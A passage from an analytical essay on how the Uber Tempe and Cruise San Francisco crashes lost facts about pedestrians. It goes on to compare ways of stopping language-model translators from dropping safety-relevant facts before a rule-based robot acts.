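| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
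| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the software treated the woman as stationary again. When a label lasted for two readings in a row, the software could estimate her movement, but it assumed she had the goal of a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted that she would travel up the left lane. She walked towards the car's lane for more than four seconds, and in that time the software never predicted that she would enter it.

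By the time the trigger fact appeared, it was too late for the rule to work as designed. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³. Under those limits, a car travelling at 44.6 mph needs, by a rough calculation, about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. The software had been tracking the pedestrian for about 3.5 seconds before the last moment at which the car could have stopped in time within those limits, and it recognised the emergency 0.9 seconds after that moment.

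Even then the car didn't brake hard. Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres, so it had added a one-second pause before any emergency action, during which the software rechecked the hazard or the human took over. When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits. The system was designed to use maximum braking only when that would prevent a collision, so it sounded a warning and began a plan to slow down gradually.

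### The crosswalk and the missing goal

The NTSB found that the software never labelled the woman as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, and the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". This finding combines two faults. The software mislabelled her, and even with the right label, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing the road, because it assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians who weren't near a crosswalk.

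According to the same report, the software could still predict a crossing path for such a person from her observed speed if it continuously detected her as a pedestrian. A correct and steady label might therefore have been enough, but one that was correct only half the time would not have been, because each change of label would have erased the history used to calculate her speed. The report doesn't fully explain why the labels were wrong, though the bicycle she was pushing may have contributed.

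Uber's test operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the software was driving, and the company used motorised dummies to train operators to watch for them. People crossing mid-block were therefore not a rare exception like those in McCarthy's boat puzzle. The people responsible for the car knew about the hazard, but the list of goals in its software didn't include crossing mid-block.

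After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it could assign the goal of crossing to a pedestrian anywhere and kept an object's history when its label changed. It also removed the one-second pause. When Uber simulated the accident with a later version, the software identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking more than four seconds before it, which prevented the crash. Uber ran this simulation itself, on an accident it already knew about, so the result shows that the fault could be fixed but is weak evidence of how the software would handle the next unusual pedestrian.

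Uber also reported that removing the pause had not increased hard braking for hazards that weren't there. By then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, so the effect on false alarms at 45 mph remains unknown.

The NTSB named the operator, not the software, as the probable cause. She was looking down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds, and would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact if she had been watching the road. The board listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system drove. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that, assuming perfect sensors, the factory system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The lost fact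 was necessary for the accident, but any of several other safeguards could have made up for it.

### San Francisco, October 2023

At about 9.29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal paused in a traffic lane. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her, ran over her and stopped, then drove on with her underneath.

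Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it had dealt with regulators after the crash. The resulting report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, includes a redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), an independent analysis by a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combines the timelines scattered through both documents.

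| Seconds from the taxi's first contact | Event |
|---|---|
| −38.3 | The taxi detects the woman and correctly labels her a pedestrian |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The taxi drops her track, which returns only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The taxi commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
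| 1.83 | It starts moving again |
| 5.8 | Uneven wheel rotation puts it into a degraded state |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

In the second movement the taxi dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision the software would in many cases pull the car over out of traffic and in others keep it where it was, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The taxi had hit the woman with its front bumper, but the software recorded a side collision, so the taxi tried to pull over when it should have made an emergency stop. Exponent calls this error the root cause of the second movement.

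The software reached the wrong finding because, Exponent concluded, it tracked the woman's position inaccurately at the moment of impact and while she was under the car. According to a passage of the analysis quoted by The Autopian, a motoring site, the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, bent towards the adjacent lane, just before impact. That probably explains why the software classified a frontal collision as a side collision.

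Her label made no difference at this stage. The taxi had labelled her correctly only now and then in the last two seconds, but its post-collision software treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian. Uber's software in Tempe had the opposite default and treated an unknown object as harmless unless it was directly in the way. Cruise's more cautious default handled uncertainty about what the car had hit, as intended. The failure happened because the software was wrong about where she was.

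### The person the taxi had already seen

Koopman emphasizes the lost track more than Exponent does. He says the taxi behaved as if it had "forgotten" a pedestrian who had been hit a few feet away, and notes that a side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not label or track them. The car stopped only because the woman's body held back a wheel, which the car registered as a fault in its ability to move. Without that fault, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

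These two accounts are compatible. Exponent identifies the false input that led the software to choose the wrong manoeuvre, and Koopman identifies evidence the software could have used to reject it. If a person was in front of the car two seconds ago and the sensors can no longer locate them, they are probably still close by. The dripping mop in aisle 4 warrants a similar inference.

Koopman recommends that before a car moves after a collision, the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be underneath it, should be unambiguous. The taxi could not have proved that nobody was underneath, so under this rule it would have stayed still and waited for its remote operators, who connected within five seconds. The rule would also leave more taxis standing in traffic after minor bumps. Koopman conjectures that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have pushed designers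 towards pulling over quickly.

The software also failed to anticipate the collision, although about 4.8 seconds before contact it had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with the two colliding. It checked each path for conflict with the taxi's own but, according to Exponent, did not consider that they might conflict with each other. By Exponent's figures, the taxi could have avoided her completely by braking as late as 0.78 seconds before contact, about half a second earlier than it did. Exponent nevertheless concludes that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the taxi had reacted to the first impact, which came more than two seconds before that point. Its claim that a human driver would probably have hit her too is more plausible, since people take longer to react.

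Cruise recalled 950 copies of the software and updated the part that detects collisions. The company states that with the update, the taxi would have remained stationary in this accident. The filing does not describe how the update works, so a reader can't tell whether Cruise improved the estimate of the person's position, changed the rule for pulling over, or both.

### Where each fact was lost

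Both accidents involved facts that went under the wrong category and facts for which the software apparently had no category at all.

| Accident | What the sensors supplied | What the software did with it | Type of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, identity | A person on foot, detected for 5.6 seconds | Labelled her vehicle, other or bicycle | Wrong category |
| Tempe, intention | Movement across the road away from a crosswalk | Had no goal of crossing to assign | No category |
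| San Francisco, before contact | A car and a pedestrian on converging paths | Compared each path only with the taxi's own | Apparently no category |
| San Francisco, after contact | A frontal impact, and legs in view of a camera | Recorded a side collision | Wrong category |

In the warehouse, these faults would correspond to a translator that writes a predicate the rule doesn't use, and to a vocabulary that lacks the needed predicate. They need different repairs. Adding "crossing mid-block" to Uber's list of goals would not have stopped the labels from flickering, and the goal would still have been missing if the labels had been steadier. Uber changed both the list and how the system handled history.

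The wrong categories also show that omission and false assertion often occur together. "A bicycle is travelling up the left lane" was false, and it replaced the true statement that a person was about to enter the car's lane. "Side collision" was also false, and it replaced the true statement that a person was under the car. A check only for missing entries would have passed both systems, since each had an entry for the object it had detected.

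The San Francisco accident also qualifies the claim that a false assertion is easier to trace than an omission. The false assertion was easier to trace there mainly because the taxi kept video, so investigators could compare the description "side collision" with pictures of a frontal one. If a warehouse keeps the belief base but discards the written report and any camera footage, an investigator has nothing to compare it with.

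### How much two accidents can establish

The logs are strong evidence that the pattern occurs outside the laboratory and of how it unfolds. The Tempe logs show the label, the predicted path and the car's response at each step, which rules out a broken sensor or a missing collision rule as the explanation. The San Francisco evidence is weaker because Exponent's text is heavily redacted and, as the legal scholar Smith (2024) notes, Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM. Koopman advises readers to assume that both documents present the most favourable picture possible. The finding about the side collision is still credible, because it places the fault in Cruise's own software.

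Neither accident shows how often vehicles fail to register people. Investigators study crashes, usually severe ones, and there is no crash if a pedestrian the car overlooked steps back in time. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the accident. If the software mishandled jaywalkers on some of those trips but an attentive operator braked, the crash record would be the same as if the software had handled them well. Uber's list of 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode includes none in which a test car struck a pedestrian.

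Official reports can also omit the decisive detail. Koopman records that Cruise's one-day and ten-day reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, left out the dragging. Anyone counting cases from those two reports would have recorded a pedestrian collision but missed that the car then dragged the pedestrian. Before the recall, NHTSA had begun investigating how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, based on two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. Readers can't tell from such a count whether the software failed to register the people or registered them and misjudged the distance.

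Cruise estimated, from past driving data and simulations, that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur with the faulty software once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. The Quinn Emanuel report describes the accident as the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in over five million miles. If the true rate were one in 10 million, the chance of at least one such collision in five million miles would be 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. At one in 100 million, it would be about 5%. The accident therefore fits the higher rate better, but one event is weak evidence. The 95% interval for one event in five million miles runs from about one in 0.9 million miles to one in 200 million.

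None of these rates applies to a language-model translator. A robotaxi's sensors produce many readings a second, and the errors in both accidents came partly from how software linked one reading to the next. The warehouse translator works from a single report, so it has no tracking history that could be lost.

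## Ways of recovering the missing fact and how well they work

Keeping an object's history, as Uber did, would not help the warehouse translator. Its engineers have to change the question the translator receives, check its output, or change what the robot does when it lacks an answer. Researchers have tested most of these remedies, but almost always on factual questions, statutes or summaries, so applying the results to ethical rules takes some guesswork.

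### Asking about every predicate

When a language model translates a scene by summarising it, the model determines which facts to include. A designer can instead have the reasoner query the model about each trigger predicate in turn and accept only "true", "false" or "unknown". The model can still answer wrongly, but it can no longer leave out a predicate such as person_near.

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, built a reasoner that asks two questions about each statement:

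1. The reasoner reaches an atomic statement, meaning one that contains no "and", "or" or "not", and passes it to a language model.
2. One prompt asks whether the model can verify the statement.
3. A separate prompt asks whether the model can refute it.
4. The system repeats both prompts and takes the majority answer to each.
5. It stores the pair of answers and reuses them whenever the statement comes up again.

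The last column below applies the four possible results to person_near.

| Can verify | Can refute | Result | What the robot could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True | Wait |
| No | Yes | False | Lower the pallet |
| No | No | Unknown | Wait and look again |
| Yes | Yes | Contradictory | Wait and call a supervisor |

From the report on aisle 4, a careful model could neither verify nor refute that a person is near. The result is "unknown", so a robot that lowers its forks only on a clear "false" stays still. The model only has to recognise that the report doesn't rule out a cleaner, which is probably easier than working out that one is there.

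This method can recover a person whom the report describes or implies. It also prevents mismatched names, because the question uses the rule's own predicate. If the camera never saw the person, the right answer is still "unknown" and the robot still waits. However, it also waits at every empty aisle whose report doesn't say the aisle is empty. If 30% of the reports on the 980 empty aisles say so, the robot stops needlessly before the other 686 lifts. A designer could avoid those stops by telling the model to answer "false" whenever a report mentions nobody, but that reintroduces the closed-world assumption inside the model.

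Allen and colleagues store the answers permanently because their logic requires each statement to keep one value while the reasoner works. But in a warehouse, a stored "false" could go out of date, as the 9.00 scan did, so the engineers would have to clear the store before each lift.

The main test used 400 question-and-answer pairs from a set of graduate-level science questions and 400 from a set of short factual questions. Half the answers were right and half were wrong. The table shows the averages for the three larger models (Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Macro-F1 here averages the F1 scores for true and false statements and counts only the pairs on which the model gave a definite verdict.

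| | Science: one question | Science: verify and refute | Factual: one question | Factual: verify and refute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 0.633 | 0.699 | 0.657 | 0.736 |
| Share with a definite verdict | 100% | 58.9% | 100% | 58.4% |
| Seconds per pair | 12.4 | 36.7 | 12.3 | 32.8 |

Asking both questions made the verdicts somewhat more reliable but left about 41% of pairs without a verdict. More of those pairs were contradictory than unknown.

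The results on the science questions suggest that the robot should lower its forks only on a clear "false", rather than wait only on a clear "true". Half the pairs were true, and the models returned a clear "true" for 21.1% of all pairs, which is at most 42% of the true ones. A robot that waited only on a clear "true" would have missed most of the true pairs. The models returned a clear "false" for 37.8% of all pairs, which is at most 76% of the false ones. A robot that lowered its forks only on a clear "false" would have stopped needlessly on at least 24% of the false pairs.

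These rates are a rough guide at best. The models are old, and they were answering hard questions from memory, whereas the warehouse model would answer an easy question about a text in its prompt. Allen and colleagues suggest adding such context but leave it for future work.

They also gave the reasoner 228 statements about medicines, including some deliberately false rules, such as one implying that Valium is not addictive. The reasoner derived 712 more statements and checked each against GPT-4o, which revealed 92 contradictions between the rules and the model's answers. Unlike answer set programming, their logic confines a contradiction to the statements involved, so the other conclusions remained usable. Checking each derived statement took six calls of about 0.11 seconds each, so checking person_near this way would take under a second.

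Allen and colleagues prove that their reasoner stays sound and complete when a language model supplies the truth values. Like the proofs about BDI agents, this proof covers the reasoning from those values but not whether the values are correct.

A designer could also ask the model for a score instead of a yes or no. *OrLog* (2026) has a language model split a query into predicates, then uses a model's plausibility score for each predicate as its probability in a logic program. A score of 0.3 for person_near would preserve the evidence from the mop, which a yes-or-no answer could discard. Someone still has to decide how high the score must be before the robot waits.

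### Translating the facts back and listing what was left over

Engineers can also let the translator work freely and check its output afterwards. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, developed a check that needs no reference translation:

1. A language model translates a text into logic.
2. The model translates the logic back into ordinary language, without seeing the original.
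3. The model translates that new text into logic.
4. A solver tests whether the two logical versions are equivalent.
5. If they differ, a model identifies the step that went wrong, repairs it and repeats the later steps, up to three times.

The tests covered 150 rules from Texas traffic law and 77 from Texas wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Before any repair, the two versions matched for 45% to 67% of the rules. With repair, they matched for 79% to 86% when one model did everything, and each repair took roughly 7 to 26 model calls.

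For the warehouse, the check has a serious weakness. The translator turns the report into four facts about tins, a charger, a door and a cart. The model turns these into a short text, which yields the same four facts, so the solver finds the two versions equivalent. The steps after the initial translation have no information about the mop, so a dropped fact will normally stay dropped. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and advise against using the translations in safety-critical systems without an expert's review.

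Their data show the same weakness. They used a separate language model to compare each original rule with its back-translation. The category closest to omission is "weakened", which seems to cover back-translations that express less than the original. It made up 10.7% of the rules that passed the solver's check and 9.7% of those that failed, so passing did not indicate that a rule had kept its full meaning.

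The check can expose some missing predicates. When the vocabulary lacked a needed predicate, the model sometimes chose a different substitute each time, and the solver detected the difference. The check would not flag a translator that writes nothing at all.

The solver can also reject faithful translations. One of the study's researchers judged 25 of the translations without seeing the solver's verdicts. Thirteen of the 14 that had passed were faithful, but so were eight of the 11 that had failed. The sample is small, and the judge was not independent.

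An equivalence test can also be too easy to pass. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) points out that any two mathematical statements pass as equivalent if a prover can prove each one separately. Under two of the paper's four prompts, a language model proved both directions for about two in five pairs that were not really equivalent. The same could happen in a warehouse. If the solver's background facts include that the robot is in aisle 4 and that the charger is running, those two statements will pass as equivalent.

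Comparing the facts with the original report avoids the main weakness of the round trip. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026), which covers statements about computer code, checks clause by clause that nothing in the text is missing from its formal version, and the reverse. It also warns that a successful round trip is not always good evidence that the translation is correct.

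AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a checker that reports what it could not translate. It tests a chatbot's answers against a company's written rules, and AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes how:

1. Language models translate the question and answer into values for a fixed list of variables.
2. A solver tests those values against the rules.
3. The result includes a list of "untranslated premises", which AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckTranslation* defines as parts of the input that correspond to premises but that the system couldn't fully translate.

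AWS gives the example of a student who claims he may hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is fake, the checker may approve the claim. AWS says the phrase "fake doctor's note" will then probably appear in the list, and advises customers to treat the list as a warning.

In aisle 4, such a list could contain the dripping mop, since none of the four facts mentions it. A robot that waited whenever the list had an entry would then not have lowered the pallet. But AWS describes the list as text that the system recognised as relevant and could not express, so it depends on the same kind of judgement that failed earlier. A designer could instead mark every phrase that produced no fact. That would reliably catch the mop, but also irrelevant details such as the colour of the tins and the hum of the charger. If an average report left three phrases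 unmatched (an invented figure), someone would have to read 3,000 phrases per 1,000 lifts.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses. This is the vendor's own figure, and it does not measure how many dropped premises end up on the list.

Neither check can find a person whom the report doesn't mention, or one who arrives later.

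### Pooling several translators

An engineer can run three translators on the same report, in case one omits the cleaner, and give the robot every fact that any of them asserts. This makes sense for facts that restrain the robot, such as person_near. But the engineer should require all three to agree on facts that permit a risky action, such as clear(aisle4), because one false assertion is enough to cause harm.

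In the thousand-lift example, the translator missed 5% of people and raised a false alarm in 1% of empty aisles. If three such translators made independent errors, and a report from any one of them stopped the lift, a person would be missed only 0.05³ = 0.0125% of the time, or once in every 400,000 lifts. At least one translator would raise a false alarm in 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3% of empty aisles, so needless stops would rise from about 10 to 29 per thousand lifts.

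The errors are unlikely to be independent, because language models learn from similar text and all three would read the same report. Let s be the share of occupied aisles that every translator misses, and r the rate at which each one independently misses the others. With n translators:

```
chance that all of them miss the person = s + (1 − s) × rⁿ
```

Suppose four of the five percentage points come from reports that every translator gets wrong, like the one on aisle 4. Then s is 0.04 and r is about 0.01. Three translators, or even a hundred, would still miss 4% of people. With three, 0.8 people per 1,000 lifts would be unprotected instead of 1, and needless stops would still triple. A second camera behind the cart would probably help more than any number of extra models because it would supply different evidence.

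Commercial systems tend to treat agreement between models as grounds for confidence. AWS runs several models and bases its confidence score on the share that produced equivalent translations. If all of them omit the cleaner, confidence is 1.0. If only one asserts person_near, its version falls below a high enough threshold, and the checker reports the translation as ambiguous. A designer could get much of the benefit of pooling by treating every ambiguous result as a reason to stop, but would lose it by following the majority.

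The evidence that different models correct each other comes from a related task. In the Texas study, having Claude diagnose the errors in GPT-5.2's translations raised the share of matching rules from 83% to 91% for traffic law and from 79% to 95% for wildlife law. It also cut the number of calls per repair by about half or more. Part of the problem was the prompt, which led GPT-5.2 to attribute errors to the first step nearly every time. When Amrollahi and colleagues reworded the prompt but kept the same model, that tendency mostly disappeared. They also used the second model to review translations, not to add facts.

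### Setting a threshold on labelled cases

Under one strong assumption, conformal prediction gives a guarantee about how many people the robot will miss, which the remedies so far do not. It uses labelled cases to choose a cut-off for a model's scores that keeps true items at a chosen rate.

In *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025) applied the method to summaries that must keep every important sentence. For one predicate, it would work like this:

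1. Collect past reports on aisles where somebody was near. Suppose there are 199.
2. Have a model score each report from 0 to 1 for how plausible it is that a person is near.
3. Choose the miss rate to allow, α, say 5%.
4. Sort the scores and take the one at position α × (n + 1), rounded down. Here that is 0.05 × 200 = 10, so the tenth-lowest score becomes the threshold.
5. Assert person_near for every new report that scores at or above the threshold.

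If the new case is just like the labelled ones, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 200 positions in the sorted list, so the chance that it falls among the lowest ten is 10/200, or 5%. Kuwahara and colleagues prove more generally that the probability of keeping what matters is at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). This holds however poor the model is, but a poor model will need a very low threshold and so will stop the robot constantly.

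The method needs many labelled cases to keep the miss rate low, because the allowed miss rate α can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of cases. Limiting misses to one in 1,000 takes at least 999 reports on occupied aisles. If people are present in 2% of lifts, the warehouse would need about 50,000 lifts to collect them. Staging the scenes would be quicker, but staged reports may not resemble real ones.

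That resemblance is the strong assumption, which statisticians call exchangeability. It requires that nothing about the cases' order or origin sets the new one apart from the labelled ones. Replacing the captioning software after calibration would break the assumption, as would calibrating on people in full view and then applying the method to a cleaner kneeling behind a cart.

Tests in other fields suggest that this matters a great deal. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026), thresholds set on one dataset and used on another failed to keep errors within the promised rate in 14 of 16 transfers. Adjusting the threshold as results came in did not fix this. A monitor that was given the right answer after every case correctly certified none of the 16. Using such a monitor in the warehouse would mean having somebody check the aisle after every lift. The study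 is a preprint by a single researcher and covers open models with up to 72 billion parameters.

*Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) gives one reason why a threshold set in one domain can work poorly in another. Models were underconfident on structured drug labels and overconfident on free-text radiology reports. The paper's method limits the share of extracted items that are false, so it guarantees precision, which is the wrong guarantee for protecting the cleaner. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) guarantees a minimum recall when detecting a language model's false answers, and it calibrates only on examples of what it is meant to detect. The warehouse procedure also does this when it calibrates only on reports about occupied aisles.

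Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee limits only the average miss rate. Suppose that in 5% of occupied aisles a wet mop is the only sign of a person, and that the model gives those reports its lowest scores. The robot could miss the person in nearly all of those aisles and still meet a 5% target. To prevent this, the designers would have to calibrate separately on reports with indirect signs, which are the hardest to collect.

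Other steps can also weaken the guarantee. Kuwahara and colleagues let users choose what fraction of the important sentences to keep, and a setting of 90% would permit the loss of one in ten, possibly including the one that mentions the person. They also test having a language model rewrite the selected sentences, and note that the guarantee doesn't cover that step. It wouldn't cover translating the sentences into predicates either. They report that the method reached its guaranteed rates on established summarisation benchmarks, using 100 labelled documents for each.

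A system can also decline to answer when its score is low. Kotte calculates how often it must do so. Let μ be its error rate on all cases and α the highest acceptable error rate on the cases it answers. If it answers a share p, its total error is at most αp from those cases plus 1 − p from the rest, which gives:

```
share it must decline ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)
```

The invented model asserted person_near for only 60 of 100 reports with indirect signs of a person, an error rate of 40%. To get the error rate down to 1% on the reports it answers, it would have to decline at least 39% of all such reports, even if its scores perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones. With realistic scores it would decline more, and the forklift would have to wait each time.

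### Looking again

A robot that waits when a fact is unknown needs a way to resume. It could request another camera view, sound its horn and listen, or ask a supervisor. All of these depend on the robot recording that the fact is unknown, which it doesn't do under default negation.

The agent also has to choose which questions to ask, because it could ask 36 if its belief base is missing 36 entries. ClarifyDelphi, which Valentina Pyatkin and colleagues published in 2023, was an early attempt to choose well in moral cases. It worked with Delphi, a model that gives short verdicts on everyday actions. When told that somebody lied to a friend, ClarifyDelphi might ask why. In training, the researchers rewarded it for questions whose possible answers would lead to different verdicts. Human judges rated its questions as more relevant and informative than those of competing systems.

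A solver can apply the same idea to explicit rules. When the facts don't settle whether a claim is true, AWS's checker returns one scenario in which it is true and another in which it is false. AWS advises comparing the two to find the missing condition and then asking the user about it. In aisle 4, lowering the pallet is allowed in the scenario where nobody is near and forbidden in the one where somebody is. The scenarios differ in person_near, so the robot asks whether anyone is near, not about the paint tins.

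The verify-and-refute method can also distinguish missing evidence from conflicting evidence. If the model can neither verify nor refute that a person is near, the robot needs more evidence, such as another camera view. If the model does both, the evidence conflicts, and asking a supervisor may help more than getting another view.

Looking again saves time but introduces new errors. Under the rule that demanded proof of absence, the thousand lifts produced 98 needless stops and left 0.1 people unprotected. Suppose a second camera view takes ten seconds, correctly clears 90% of the empty aisles and wrongly clears 2% of the occupied ones (invented rates). At five minutes for each remaining stop, the time lost to needless stops falls from about eight hours to a little over one. But 19.9 of the 20 people were safe because the robot had stopped, and the second look clears it to lower its load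 on 2% of them. The number unprotected rises from 0.1 to about 0.5. That is still half the default rule's figure, but the strict rule keeps its advantage only if the second look is very accurate.

A second look can find a person whom the original report left out or who walked in afterwards. It is a poor remedy when waiting is dangerous, for example if a patrol robot has to decide whether somebody needs an ambulance.

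### How close the tests come to ethical rules

None of the tests described here measured how often a verified ethical rule applied when it should have.

| Remedy | What researchers tested | What separates the test from the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Asking about each predicate | Science and factual questions, and statements about medicines | The models answered from memory and had no scene to read |
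| Round-trip translation | Texas traffic and wildlife law | The texts were rules, not descriptions of a situation |
| Pooling translators | A second model diagnosing errors in legal translations | Nobody pooled the facts |
| Conformal thresholds | Earnings calls, news, scientific papers and medical conversations | The method kept important sentences, not the trigger facts of a rule |
| Asking for more information | Everyday moral situations, in ClarifyDelphi | A model gave the verdicts, with no verified rules |

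The Texas traffic laws and ClarifyDelphi come closest to a test of a remedy on ethical rules, because traffic law protects people from vehicles and ClarifyDelphi's questions concern morally salient facts. An actual test would require scene reports in which people had already marked the trigger facts, including reports where the only sign of a person is indirect.

### Facts that nobody named

All five remedies rely at least partly on a list of predicates written in advance. Suppose gas is leaking in aisle 4 and lowering a metal load could strike a spark. If the rules have no predicate for gas, the reasoner never queries it, and three translators with the same vocabulary can't record it. There are also no labelled cases for setting a threshold, and the agent doesn't look again because it has no entry marked "unknown".

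The objection is weaker against the coverage check. If the report mentions a smell near the charger, that phrase produces no fact, and the check can flag it as untranslated, as it did with the fake doctor's note. But the check works only if the report mentions the smell, and it doesn't determine what the robot should do about the smell.

One option is to end every set of questions with an open one, such as "Is there anything else here that could make lowering the pallet dangerous?" The answer would be free text, which no rule can use directly, so any answer other than "no" would have to set the catch-all predicate unusual_danger and stop the robot. The tests in simulated homes suggest that such a question would miss some hazards and cause many needless stops. Newer models may well do better, but that would need to be tested.

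The other response is to stop the robot whenever a scene is unfamiliar. The designers could score how closely each new report resembles past reports from routine lifts, and stop the robot if the score falls in the lowest 1% of scores for those past reports. By the same reasoning as in conformal prediction, this would halt only about 1% of routine lifts, as long as routine lifts stay the same. The designers could therefore predict how many routine lifts would be halted, but not how many dangerous scenes would be caught, because a scene can be dangerous without looking unusual. The report on aisle 4, for example, described tins, a charger, a door and a cart, which are all ordinary things to find in a warehouse.

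Each reply can catch some hazards that the other misses. A model might mention the smell of gas in a scene that otherwise looks routine, and an odd report might stop the robot even if the model identifies no danger in it. Both miss a hazard if the report looks ordinary and the model doesn't recognise the warning sign.

After a stop, engineers can add the missing predicate. AWS similarly recommends adding variables for missing concepts when relevant text goes untranslated. For a verified agent, the engineers would also have to write a rule that uses the new predicate and run the proofs again. That is quick for a small rule set but took days for the humanoid robot with three tasks. The list of predicates then covers gas leaks, provided that someone recognised the gas as the reason for the stop.

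The objection is therefore right that a guarantee built on a list doesn't cover anything outside the list. It doesn't apply to the accident in aisle 4, because person_near was on the list and one direct question about it could have kept the forks up.
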